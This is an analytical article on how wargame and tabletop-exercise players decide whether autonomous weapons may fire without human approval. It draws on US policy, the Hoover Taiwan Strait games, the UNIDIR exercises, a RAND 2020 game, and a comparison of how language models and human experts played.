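# When wargame players hand firing decisions to machines, and whether they take them back

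## What do players decide when they set a weapon's authority to fire?

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in an invented conflict and face the consequences, with no real forces involved. Play is divided into moves. In each move, the players receive a situation, decide what to do, and learn what happened as a result. A tabletop exercise is similar but looser. Participants talk through their decisions in a scenario, often without an active opponent.

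In some of these exercises, players also decide how far weapons may choose and attack targets without further human approval. Few cases have been published, and their results differ. In a 2020 game at RAND, a US research institute, players used autonomy settings as signals and the game ended in escalation. Every group in a 2025 session at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, kept a human in charge of firing. To compare such results, we need to know the specific options players had, not just whether they chose "more autonomy" or "less autonomy".

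### From detection to firing

An engagement is an attack on a particular target, from detecting and identifying it to firing. It has roughly six steps.

A sensor such as a radar detects an object, and software tracks it. Somebody or something then identifies the object from its shape, speed, radio emissions or reply to an electronic challenge. The next step is to choose which object to attack and with what. Whoever holds engagement authority, the right to decide that a particular target will be attacked, then decides whether to approve the attack. That person checks the target against the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are orders on when and against whom a force may fire. A glossary of military AI terms from Brookings (2024), a Washington think tank, lists this check as part of "target validation". After the weapon fires, somebody assesses whether it hit and whether to shoot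 again.

Three settings divide these steps between people and machines.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Machine suggests, person checks | Machine, while a person watches | Machine |
| Choose | Machine may propose, person decides | Machine, while a person watches | Machine |
| Approve | Person, for each attack | Nobody, but a person can stop the attack | Nobody, and no one can step in in time |
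| Fire | Machine, after approval | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine |
| Assess | Person, using the machine's data | Machine, while a person watches | Machine, if anything does |

Delegation, which happens in the row for approval, means giving a machine engagement authority, usually within limits. If the operator does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop holds fire, while one with a human on the loop shoots. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air-defence systems have had an automatic, on-the-loop mode since the 1980s, according to the Center for a New American Security's 2021 paper *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. The mode exists for raids too large for operators to handle, and the crew can quickly return the system to human control.

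When the human is taken out of the loop, people still make decisions, but they make them earlier. CNAS describes two orders of events. A person either picks the target and then activates the weapon, or activates the weapon and leaves it to pick the target. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion piece by Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), describes a case of the second kind, in which a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. Before launch, its operators had programmed it to destroy a category of target, propane tanks at a gas station. It flew with no link back to them, so nobody could correct it after launch. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

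A weapon's hardware does not always determine its authority to fire, so the setting is a real decision for a commander and makes sense to put to a player. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as a weapon with an operator on the loop, able to carry out a whole mission while a person supervises. But Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call on each target. Users were running the drone with less autonomy than it was technically capable of.

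The labels in the table are less exact than they look. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should drop them, partly because which label applies depends on where one draws the loop. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on it if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The same problem arises when a fighter pilot gives an uncrewed wingman a general instruction and the wingman works out the attack itself.

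DiNapoli also objects that the labels set no standard for the quality of the human's involvement. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), humans were in the loop both times, but automation contributed to their failure to understand what the system was doing. So when a group of players reports that it kept a human in the loop, it has reported who fires the weapon, but not how much that person would know when firing it.

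### The limits on the authority

The loop setting determines a machine's level of authority to fire. Players' orders must also specify which targets it may fire on, where, for how long, and in response to what trigger, as well as who may change any of these settings.

Restricting a weapon to certain targets can greatly reduce the risk of an unintended attack. CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. Nobody supervised it once it was active, but CNAS rates the risk of an unintended attack as extremely low because the mine did not target surface ships, there was nothing civilian at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

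A wider or longer search can make people less willing to let a weapon fire on its own. LOCAAS, a small US flying weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War, could fly up to 70 miles and search a 62-square-mile area for missile launchers that matched its stored library of targets. It passed its tests, but defence officials never fielded it, because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area or time increased.

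A trigger is a condition that switches the authority on, such as a raid of more than a certain number of missiles. Predelegation is authority that a commander grants in advance for use if a stated condition occurs, such as loss of contact with headquarters. A cautious order about who may change the setting might let anyone on watch narrow the authority but only the commander widen it.

These limits can matter more than the level. A mine that is out of the loop but attacks only submarines in one stretch of deep sea could arguably do less harm than a supervised battery with permission to fire at anything flying near a civilian air route. A game that records only "in", "on" or "out" will wrongly rank the mine as the more dangerous of the two.

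US and NATO air-defence forces have long used three weapons control orders to widen or narrow the authority to fire. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at aircraft that they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at any aircraft that they have not positively identified as friendly, which includes aircraft that nobody can identify. The orders don't determine who approves each shot, so a battery can be at "weapons free" with a person approving every launch, or at "weapons tight" in automatic mode.

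### What US policy requires

US policy does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the latest revision, pointed out that the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its latest revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

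The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. An autonomous weapon, once active, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is "operator-supervised" if its design allows an operator to step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Just Security matches semi-autonomous weapons roughly to a human in the loop and operator-supervised weapons to a human on the loop. The match is loose, because a homing missile that nobody can recall after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if a person chose its target.

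The directive also contains several of the limits described above. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need. One exemption from this review covers operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave too little time or bring too many weapons at once. It applies only when these weapons target equipment rather than people.

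Nobody has officially defined "appropriate". US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the setting a weapon operates in.

The text has been under revision during 2026. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. The same month the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgment standard and the review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also spell out the standard by requiring human supervision, a means of stopping the weapon, and records of how it selected targets. In mid-November an AFP report, Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), still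 gave the central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgement", as the American position.

No blanket ban stops players on a US team from putting a weapon on the loop, or even out of it, but those who do so are assuming that their superiors have approved that kind of weapon for that use.

### A captain's order

Suppose the captain of a destroyer expects an attack. At 14:00 the captain writes: "Until 16:00 the defence system may fire at incoming missiles without further approval. It may not fire at aircraft."

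The order sets two levels at once. The human is on the loop against missiles, as long as an operator stays at the console and can stop the system. The human remains in the loop against aircraft and must approve every shot. The order lasts two hours and has no trigger apart from the clock. The word "incoming" only implies the area, and a careful captain would add a distance. The order also does not specify who may change it, so if the captain is asleep or out of reach at 15:55, the officer on watch does not know whether to extend it.

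An invented example shows why a captain might want this. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, first seen 25 kilometres away, arrives in 83 seconds. If an officer needs 20 seconds to check and approve each target, six missiles arriving together would take 120 seconds. The officer can approve at most four, the last about three seconds before impact, which is too late to be of much use. The directive's exemption exists for this sort of attack, and the captain's order falls within it. If the captain sent the operator away, the exemption would no longer apply.

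A fast, low object appears at 14:40. If the system classes it as an aircraft, the decision goes to a person. If the system wrongly classes it as a missile, it fires unless the operator notices the mistake in time. Excluding aircraft therefore depends on identifying them correctly, and a person in charge of identification can also get it wrong. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board, which CNAS attributes to cognitive overload among the ship's commanders.

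The other side can see what the ship does but not the captain's order. Suppose the object was an uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft, and its owners strike back because they take the shot as the captain's decision to start a fight. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act, here the captain's order, widens or worsens a conflict through an effect on the other side that nobody intended. Brookings defines a close equivalent, "unintentional escalation", in terms of thresholds that "one or more of the participants" consider significant, so a threshold that only the opponent recognises is enough.

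### How a game puts the choice to players

Designers can offer the decision in at least three forms, and the captain's order would come out differently in each.

One form is a setting on each unit. The player marks every ship or drone squadron as in, on or out of the loop, and may change the mark on a later move. These marks are easy to count and compare across moves. But the captain would have to mark the whole destroyer "on the loop", so the record would omit the protection for aircraft and the two-hour limit.

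A menu of rules of engagement records more of the detail. Players pick from written options, such as "automatic fire at missiles only". If the designer left out the option the captain wants, the captain has to pick a wider or narrower one, and an analyst may mistake the gap in the menu for a player's preference.

In open discussion the captain can say the sentence, explain it, and add conditions when somebody objects. This form brings out reasons better than the other two. It is also the hardest to score, because two groups can both say they kept "a human in charge" when one means a person approving each shot and the other means a person watching a screen.

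## Do expert players let the machine fire when they are offered the choice?

In the few published accounts that record a choice, expert players usually kept a person in charge of firing. The paper on the largest experiment, which had 214 players, does not report how many teams chose each setting.

### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

The Hoover Institution's wargaming group designed a two-move game to study how an AI-enabled weapon might affect a crisis between the United States and China. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports how 214 national security experts played it in 48 teams. The players came from universities, intelligence agencies, the armed forces and government, and the sample leaned towards an American perspective. China's part was scripted, so no team faced a live opponent who could react to its choices.

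The game takes place in 2026. In April an unusually large group of Chinese bombers enters Taiwan's air defence zone. In May the United States promises Taiwan missiles that would make an invasion less likely to succeed, but the island would need up to 1,000 American advisers to put them into service. In June China holds exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion, and a US carrier strike group led by the USS Ronald Reagan heads for the strait. The Chinese coast guard orders the group to leave. Chinese maritime militia boats manoeuvre dangerously close to the American ships, while fighters from China fly overhead and lock their missile systems onto the ships. When a US helicopter brings extra guards to a destroyer with a mechanical fault, the militia shoot at it with light weapons. Nobody is hurt, and the American commander does not fire back.

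The slides for players, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), then explain why they might want to delegate. The crews are overworked, and crewed defences cannot respond quickly enough to the growing number of threats. A new AI system could help by linking the defences of every ship in the group, telling friend from foe and prioritising targets. It has passed all its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. It can run fully autonomously or with a human in the loop for the decision to fire. Full autonomy makes it 25–30% more effective in combat because it engages targets faster.

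The players take the roles of senior officials just below cabinet level, such as the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The strike group's commander has asked to switch the system on. Only the president can allow that, and wants the officials' advice. Their advice should serve three priorities, in this order: protect the lives of US service members, minimise damage to the strike group's ships, and avoid escalating the crisis with China.

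Taken literally, these priorities favour letting the machine fire, because a faster defence protects the crews and ships, and only the last priority calls for restraint. But a team could also argue that keeping a human in the loop protects American lives, since a mistaken shot might provoke an attack that kills sailors. The promised gain from full autonomy was also moderate. On a simple reading, ships that could stop ten attackers with a person approving each shot would stop twelve or thirteen without one.

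### Seven orders to choose from

Each team discussed the crisis, described the outcome it wanted, and then picked from a menu of seven orders.

| Order | What it means |
|---|---|
| Fire at Chinese vessels close to the strike group | The mission commander may use any suitable weapon |
| Hold fire unless fired upon | US forces may shoot back but not shoot first |
| Hold fire without the president's approval | Only the president can permit firing |
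| Automated defences on auto-fire | The AI picks the target and decides to fire |
| Automated defences on manual firing control | The AI picks the target and a person decides whether to fire |
| Human control of targeting and firing | A person makes both decisions |
| Hold fire at all costs | Nobody fires |

Teams could tick as many orders as they liked. A team that ticked both "hold fire unless fired upon" and "auto-fire" would presumably have wanted the machine to return fire but never to shoot first.

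The menu is too coarse, as menus of rules of engagement often are. "Auto-fire" does not specify whether a sailor watches the system and can stop it, so the answers don't show whether teams wanted a human on the loop or out of it. No order limits the AI to certain targets, a certain distance from the ships or a certain number of hours. A team that wanted automatic fire against missiles but human approval for shots at crewed boats could say so only in discussion or in its written answer.

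### A better machine and a better crew

Before choosing, each team received randomly assigned descriptions of the system's accuracy and the crew's training. In tests, the system had assessed threats correctly either 70–85% or 95–99% of the time. The crew had either basic training, much of it on computers, or thorough training on a system that had been tested in high-stress conditions much like the crisis.

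The gap in accuracy is large. The second move of the game mentions hundreds of incidents over three days. If the system had to assess 200 of them, the more accurate version would get 2 to 10 wrong and the less accurate version 30 to 60. Players did not learn how many of these errors would be shots at harmless boats and how many would be missed threats.

Neither accuracy nor training had a statistically detectable effect on the human teams' choices. In an earlier version of the paper, based on 107 experts in 21 teams, Lamparth and colleagues noted a tendency for accuracy to matter, but it was too weak to count as a finding. The tendency no longer appeared in the results after the sample doubled.

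Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, explained the purpose of such variations in its panel discussion *Women of Wargaming* (2025). Designers do not know how well a new technology will perform in war, so she creates several versions of the world, in which the technology works well, badly or somewhere in between, and checks whether players act differently. If an outcome occurs in every version, she considers it probable.

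Applying that test here requires the share of human teams that chose each order, which Lamparth and colleagues do not print. They report how human teams differed from teams simulated by AI, and say that they have put their data on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their index of aggressiveness does not show these shares, because it counts all three weapon settings as aggressive, even the one in which a person makes both decisions.

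The missing acceptance rates matter because accuracy would have had no effect whether nearly every team rejected auto-fire at both accuracy levels or half the teams accepted it at both. With roughly 24 teams at each level, only a large difference was likely to show up.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a similar null result from randomised crisis games in early 2023, whose players had at least ten years of experience in national security. The designers varied what players knew about a rival power's use of AI and saw no effect on strategy. These players were not choosing a firing setting, but both results would make sense if experts arrive with their own way of handling a crisis and do not rethink it over one technical detail.

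### A misfire whatever the team advised

In the second move, the president has switched the weapon on regardless of the team's advice. Three days later, a US destroyer connected to the system fires on militia boats, causing heavy Chinese casualties. People in China treat the dead fishermen as heroes and call on their government to punish the United States. America's allies stay silent, waiting to see how the United States responds.

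Each team is then randomly assigned one of two Chinese responses. Some teams learn that China is moving to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan. Others learn that China is outraged but calling for calm, and that its boats have pulled back from the strike group. China's response changed what human teams chose, while accuracy and training did not.

The accident is scripted, so a team that advised a human in the loop faces the same deaths as a team that advised auto-fire. The game therefore provides no evidence on which setting causes more accidents. The second menu offers responses such as military action, diplomacy, economic punishment and cyber operations. It has no settings for the weapon, so the answers do not show whether teams would have switched it off.

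### The same crisis from China's side

The clearest report of what players chose comes from a journalist who took part. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article from June, describes a Hoover session held in Washington in autumn 2025. The players were a bipartisan group of political staffers and China specialists. They played vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, which commands the country's armed forces, and had to advise President Xi Jinping.

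Their problem mirrored the American one. Ships and aircraft from both sides crowded the area, and a Chinese commander wanted to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every ship. The hub might save a few vital seconds in an attack, and it had reached 95% accuracy in tests, but it had never been used in combat. After a tense discussion, Keating's group recommended using it with a human in the loop. Every other group also kept a human in the loop, despite assurances about the system's reliability, and according to Keating they stuck to that decision however dangerous the crisis became.

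The system fired anyway. A few days later it malfunctioned, attacked a US vessel and killed a number of Americans. US ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence suggested that President Trump was close to declaring an alliance with the island. This accident was also scripted, so it doesn't show that human approval is a poor safeguard.

The players switched the AI on and let it do everything short of firing, which is close to "manual firing control" on the American menu. It is less clear whose approval the system needed to fire. Keating writes that the setting would "require us to give a final order", and in the game "us" meant some of China's most senior officers. The system would lose nearly all of its speed advantage if every shot had to wait for them, but would keep much more of it if an officer on each ship could approve.

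Keating has since questioned how much the human adds. In a July podcast, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), he asked what it means to have a human in the loop if that person gets all their information from AI. He also mentioned automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system by default. The concern applies directly when the AI picks the target and a person only decides whether to fire.

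The groups stuck to their decision as the crisis worsened, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because a machine's mistake made the crisis worse and so gave them one more reason to keep a person in charge. Keating describes no ship being lost because someone approved a shot too late. He also does not give the number of groups or their reasons, and he had agreed not to name or quote the other players.

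### Language models in the same game

Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models from 2023–24, all since superseded, play the American side: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each game, one model wrote the discussion of a whole six-person team and then chose its orders. All three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the human teams did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often had the AI pick targets for a person to approve. At least some human teams therefore did not choose that option, but the comparison doesn't show whether they wanted more control or less. GPT-3.5 chose auto-fire in about 18 more games per hundred than GPT-4o did, and its use of auto-fire rose by about 14 games per hundred when the researchers included the president's three priorities in the briefing. The simulated players rarely disagreed, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers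 described them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. The models' behaviour also depended on the set-up. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a December 2023 game at George Mason University that adapted Hoover's scenario, in which GPT-4 was consistently more defensive than the human team. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, still lists sensitivity to prompts as a problem with AI players, so simulated teams are a poor substitute for the missing human figures.

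### What experts wanted at each step of an attack

Hoover's players chose one setting for a whole defence system. A series of tabletop exercises at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) divided the choice by the steps of an attack. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) reports on six regional exercises held between September 2020 and June 2021. The participants were 198 technical, military and legal experts from 75 countries, including the United States and Russia but not China. Governments nominated some of them, and UNIDIR invited the rest as independent experts.

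The experts considered four attacks on land during a war between two states, with no opponent to play against and no crisis to manage. The attacks differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether there were people in it, whether its location was known, and how great the risk was to civilians and civilian buildings. For each step, the experts picked the most suitable of four levels of control: a human in the loop, a human on the loop, a human out of the loop, or full direct control, in which the machine does nothing by itself. Technical experts judged what was feasible, military experts what was useful, and legal experts what was lawful.

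| Step | What the experts preferred |
|---|---|
| Find, fix and track the target | This step had the most room for autonomy. Technical and military experts leaned towards a human on or out of the loop. Legal experts preferred a human in the loop where the risk to civilians was higher. |
| Make final checks on risk, orders and law | Where the risk to civilians was higher, legal experts leaned towards full direct control, while technical and military experts also accepted a human in the loop. Where it was lower, all three groups accepted looser control. |
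| Fire | This step had the strictest control in most scenarios. Where the target's location was known and civilians faced little or no risk, opinions spread almost evenly over all four levels. |
| Assess the result | Opinions varied most here. Technical and legal experts clustered around full direct control or a human in the loop. Military experts spread across in, on and out of the loop. |

The experts did not reach consensus, but most wanted people to stay involved in some form. Few chose either full direct control or a human out of the loop at every step. Persi Paoli and colleagues conclude that a weapon that carries out the whole attack without any human control or supervision is not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. Autonomy in particular steps might be all three, depending on the circumstances.

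The experts mostly wanted limits concerning the target and the people around it. Many were willing to consider a weapon that fires by itself if the target's location was known and the risk to civilians was low. Legal experts thought supervision could be sufficient if a person approved the machine's actions, or was merely able to veto them, but they assumed that the operators could stay in contact with the weapon. Military experts saw no reason to field a weapon whose behaviour they could not predict or constrain.

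In the exercises, military experts named limits on area and time among the factors that would decide which tasks to automate, but the summary report records no agreed distance or duration. The case of LOCAAS, a US flying weapon, showed why this gap is important.

These preferences differ as evidence from moves in a wargame because the experts rated what would be suitable without facing the consequences. The organisers used the scores mainly to start discussion and did not try to collect statistically significant data. The scenarios also left out the enemy's capabilities and the state of the experts' own forces, which some experts considered essential to their answers. For example, someone who does not know how many missiles the enemy has cannot easily judge whether human approval would be too slow.

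### Settled caution, or time to be cautious?

The restraint in these exercises has two plausible explanations. Experts may have a settled view that a person should approve each attack, even under pressure. Or they may have been cautious only because the scenarios gave them time, in which case they would hand over the decision once human approval became too slow.

Hoover's game gave players a lot of time. They read that crewed defences were too slow, but did not experience it. They advised a president from around a table and planned for the coming week. The Chinese side had harassed American ships and shot at a helicopter without hurting anyone, and no missiles were on their way. Turning down a 25–30% gain in effectiveness was much easier for these players, who would lose no ship in the game without it, than it would be for the destroyer captain facing six missiles at once.

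The lack of an effect from accuracy is weak evidence of settled caution. If teams had been weighing speed against the risk of error, a fall in the error rate from 15–30% to 1–5% should have persuaded some of them to choose auto-fire. But this argument only works if most teams rejected auto-fire in the first place, and the paper does not show that they did. Keating's account reports a unanimous choice, but only for systems that were already fairly accurate, so it can't show whether accuracy mattered.

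The George Mason game suggests that experts in this crisis were not simply reluctant to use force. Its human team told the strike group's commander to reach a stranded destroyer, using lethal force if nothing less would work. The team also ordered a cyber operation against Chinese jamming and threatened to escort merchant ships through a blockade. If experts are that willing to risk a fight, their restraint over auto-fire may come more from reluctance to let a machine fire than from reluctance to fire at all. However, Jaffer and Jones describe only one human team, and its response options did not include an autonomous weapon, so the game cannot show what the team would have done with one.

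In the UNIDIR exercises, experts also had plenty of time, yet many of them accepted looser control when civilians were safe and the target's location was known. So if they had a settled view, it was roughly that human control should be tighter when a mistake would do more harm, not that a person must approve every shot. In Hoover's scenario, a mistake could kill fishermen and start a war between nuclear powers, so experts who think this way would want a person to approve each shot there even if they had accepted auto-fire elsewhere.

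Group discussion may also have made the answers more cautious. Schneider told the Hoover Institution panel that after her games about crises on the edge of nuclear war, many men said they had wanted to be more aggressive, or to use nuclear weapons, but the group had talked them out of it. If the same thing happened in the Taiwan Strait game, a team's order would not reflect the views of members who wanted auto-fire. A commander at sea may have to decide without such a discussion.

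The evidence fits players who weigh how serious a mistake would be better than it fits players who follow a fixed rule. It doesn't show whether they would stay as cautious in a fast attack, because Hoover's designers varied the machine's accuracy, the crew's training and China's attitude, but not the time available. To find out, they could tell half the teams that a missile raid would arrive in 80 seconds and that a person could approve only some of the shots needed to stop it. If those teams chose auto-fire no more often than the others, there would be a much stronger case that players stay cautious under time pressure. The result could go the other way, since players in the 2020 RAND game made more use of autonomy and the crisis escalated.

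## What happened when both sides had autonomous forces?

Hoover's players had one new system to switch on, and their opponent followed a script. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a game in which both sides had autonomous forces and could respond to each other. The game ended with a missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The escalation does look inadvertent, but speed explains little of it.

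### The scenario

Wong described the set-up in an interview, RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game is set in a future where China dominates its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All four countries have AI and autonomous systems. Wong's team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at the same speed.

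Junichi Fukuda retold the game move by move in a December 2020 article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation. He noted that neither China nor the United States had deployed such forces forward on a large scale at that time. Players on both sides were therefore commanding weapons that nobody had used in this way.

RAND reports that players chose different autonomy settings for their systems to signal resolve and commitment. Letting a ship's defences fire by themselves presumably shows resolve because firing no longer depends on a crew who might hesitate, but an opponent cannot see the setting unless someone reveals it. Fukuda mentions a firing setting only once, for the missile defences on Japanese and American warships.

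Neither RAND's summary nor Fukuda's article gives the number of players, lists the settings, or explains how the game produced the decisions of China's AI. Those decisions could have come from a player, an umpire or a written rule. The strangest move in the game, a blockade by a single ship, came from this AI, so it may reflect somebody's idea of how a machine would think rather than what a real system would do.

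### From a cyberattack to a missile attack

China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that helped Chinese commanders make decisions. The attack had little effect because China's carriers were not very modern. Fukuda mentions no Chinese reply.

Japan and the United States then held large joint exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls. China, which also claims the islands, only watched. The two allies set the missile defences on their warships to full autonomy. Fukuda distinguishes this kind of automatic mode from one with a human on the loop, so the setting was probably closer to a human out of the loop, though the ships' crews could presumably have switched the system off.

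China next attempted a limited blockade of Japan, and its AI sent one destroyer to close one port. Fukuda writes that China acted on the AI's instructions, which leaves open whether a Chinese officer reviewed the plan first. The blockade bewildered the Americans, who could see no point in it, and it failed.

After that failure, China escalated to unrestricted submarine operations, which usually means attacking merchant ships without warning. It used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels from leaving port, and the campaign sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Fukuda does not say whether a person or a machine selected that ship as a target.

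Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, including uncrewed autonomous aircraft, to counter the blockade. China shot these aircraft down, again at an unknown setting. Japan and the United States decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew inside, causing the first deaths in the game. Humans seem to have made the decision to sink it, since Fukuda describes the two allies as relying mainly on people to make decisions.

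China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the two fleets around the Senkakus. The ships used their missile defences but still suffered some damage and casualties. Fukuda does not say whether those defences were still set to full autonomy, although this was the one moment in the story when the setting would have mattered in combat.

The allies pulled their fleets out of range of China's missiles, and China declared victory. The game stopped there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

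### The first deaths

Before the game, Wong's team had speculated that autonomous forces might lead to a world where robots destroyed only each other and nobody cared or even noticed. The game looked a little like that at first, because the cargo ship and the aircraft were uncrewed and no one had died. That changed when the submarine sank, which Wong told RAND "really raised the temperature".

The moves fit this description. Before the deaths, China had sent one destroyer to one port, sunk one cargo ship and shot down some aircraft. China responded to the deaths by attacking two fleets.

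The deaths may not be the only reason for the jump, because the submarine was also the first crewed warship either side had lost. A government might retaliate for the loss of an expensive warship even if everyone on board survived. The crew and the submarine were lost together, so there is no way to tell from this game how much each loss contributed. Wong's account still deserves some weight because it describes how the game felt to people who were there, which a list of moves does not record.

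The earlier losses also drew military responses, even though they killed nobody. Fukuda suggests that China may have seen little risk in attacking the cargo ship and the aircraft because they were uncrewed. But Japan and the United States responded to the campaign against shipping by sending forces to hunt submarines, and to the loss of the aircraft by killing a submarine crew. Even if an attacker sees little risk in hitting an uncrewed target, the owner may see the attack as part of a campaign that has to stop.

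This difference may help explain two RAND findings that seem to conflict. RAND found that crewed systems may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones, but also that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to security. Both could be true if the second finding is mainly about allies. Japan could feel well protected by uncrewed American aircraft, while China felt freer to shoot at them.

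### RAND's grid

RAND concluded that different mixes of people and machines could change how a conflict escalates. Its report sets out these mixes in a grid, which Fukuda describes. One axis is whether people or machines make most of the decisions, and the other is whether the forces on the battlefield are mostly people or mostly machines.

According to RAND, escalation is less likely, and a miscalculation does less harm, when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting. People can keep a situation under control, and losing machines rather than lives creates less pressure to retaliate. The reverse arrangement, where machines decide and people are in the line of fire, is the most dangerous because decisions come too fast for anyone to intervene and the losses are human.

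Fukuda does not rate the other two combinations. One is the traditional force, in which people both decide and fight. The other, in which machines do both, might get into fights easily, but its first losses would be equipment.

RAND placed Japan and the United States mainly in the safer corner and China mainly in the dangerous one. China left many battlefield decisions to AI, which confused the Americans, but its forces were less modern and it still sent crews to sea. This lack of modernisation protected the carrier from the cyberattack, since the ship could manage without Laoshi, but it also meant the submarine had people aboard.

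The grid fits China's last move well, since China had lost people and retaliated heavily, but it fits the move before that less well. Japan and the United States had lost only machines, which should have made them less inclined to retaliate, yet they were the first to kill anyone. Their earlier restraint does fit the grid. They put up with the blockade and the loss of a cargo ship before killing anyone, and they might well have struck back sooner if China had sunk a cargo ship with 20 sailors aboard.

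The grid also classifies each side as a whole, which gives little information about what a particular weapon may shoot at. The only weapons that Fukuda explicitly describes as fully autonomous were the missile defences on Japanese and American ships, and those ships had crews. Classified individually, the ships would fall in the dangerous corner of the grid, where a machine decides and people are exposed to the consequences. China did not react to these defences. A defence that fires only at incoming missiles gives an opponent few chances to set it off.

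A player controls only half of the grid during a crisis. A commander can change a weapon's firing setting between moves, but the navy decided whether its submarines would need crews when it bought them years earlier.

### The price of caution

RAND also saw a drawback in the allies' approach. By keeping decisions with people and sending machines into danger, Japan and the United States lowered the risk of escalation but became passive, and China took the lead in determining when the conflict would escalate. Fukuda calls this an unavoidable conclusion of the game and says RAND considers it important for the two countries in deciding how to keep humans in the loop.

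That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the two sides had different aims as well as different forces. China was the dominant power and announced at the start that it would impose its will, while the others were trying to hold it back. A country defending the existing order will often wait for its challenger to act, whether people or machines make its decisions. If the allies had relied on AI and China on human officers, China might still have initiated most of the action.

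The allies sometimes took the initiative. They launched the cyberattack, began the exercises and chose to sink the submarine. China seems to have gained very little from its AI. The blockade the AI directed failed, and China's most effective action was firing a large number of missiles, a tactic it could have chosen without AI.

China's declared victory is also a poor measure of success. China had driven the fleets out of missile range, but it had lost a submarine and its crew, and its carriers might have been the next target. One more move could have changed which side seemed to have benefited from letting machines decide.

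### How much was speed?

RAND states that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame". Wong told RAND that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage.

Burgess Laird, who contributed to the report, describes two ways speed could do this in his essay on a possible conflict between the United States and Russia, *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). The first is fear. A state that faces weapons able to decide at machine speed may expect a sudden, crippling attack and feel pressure to strike first. Once fighting has begun, the fear of losing just as quickly may push it to escalate. The second is loss of control. If military action moves faster than political decisions, leaders have no time to exchange messages or look for a way out.

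Neither mechanism is easy to find in the moves as Fukuda tells them.

| Step | What seems to have caused it | Did speed play a part? |
|---|---|---|
| US cyberattack on the carrier | China's declaration that it would impose its will | Probably not. The United States chose to open this way. |
| Missile defences on full autonomy | The allies' wish to show what their defences could do | The setting allowed very fast fire, but Fukuda mentions nothing for the defences to shoot at. |
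| One-ship blockade | Instructions from China's AI | Probably not. The Americans' problem was that they could not understand it. |
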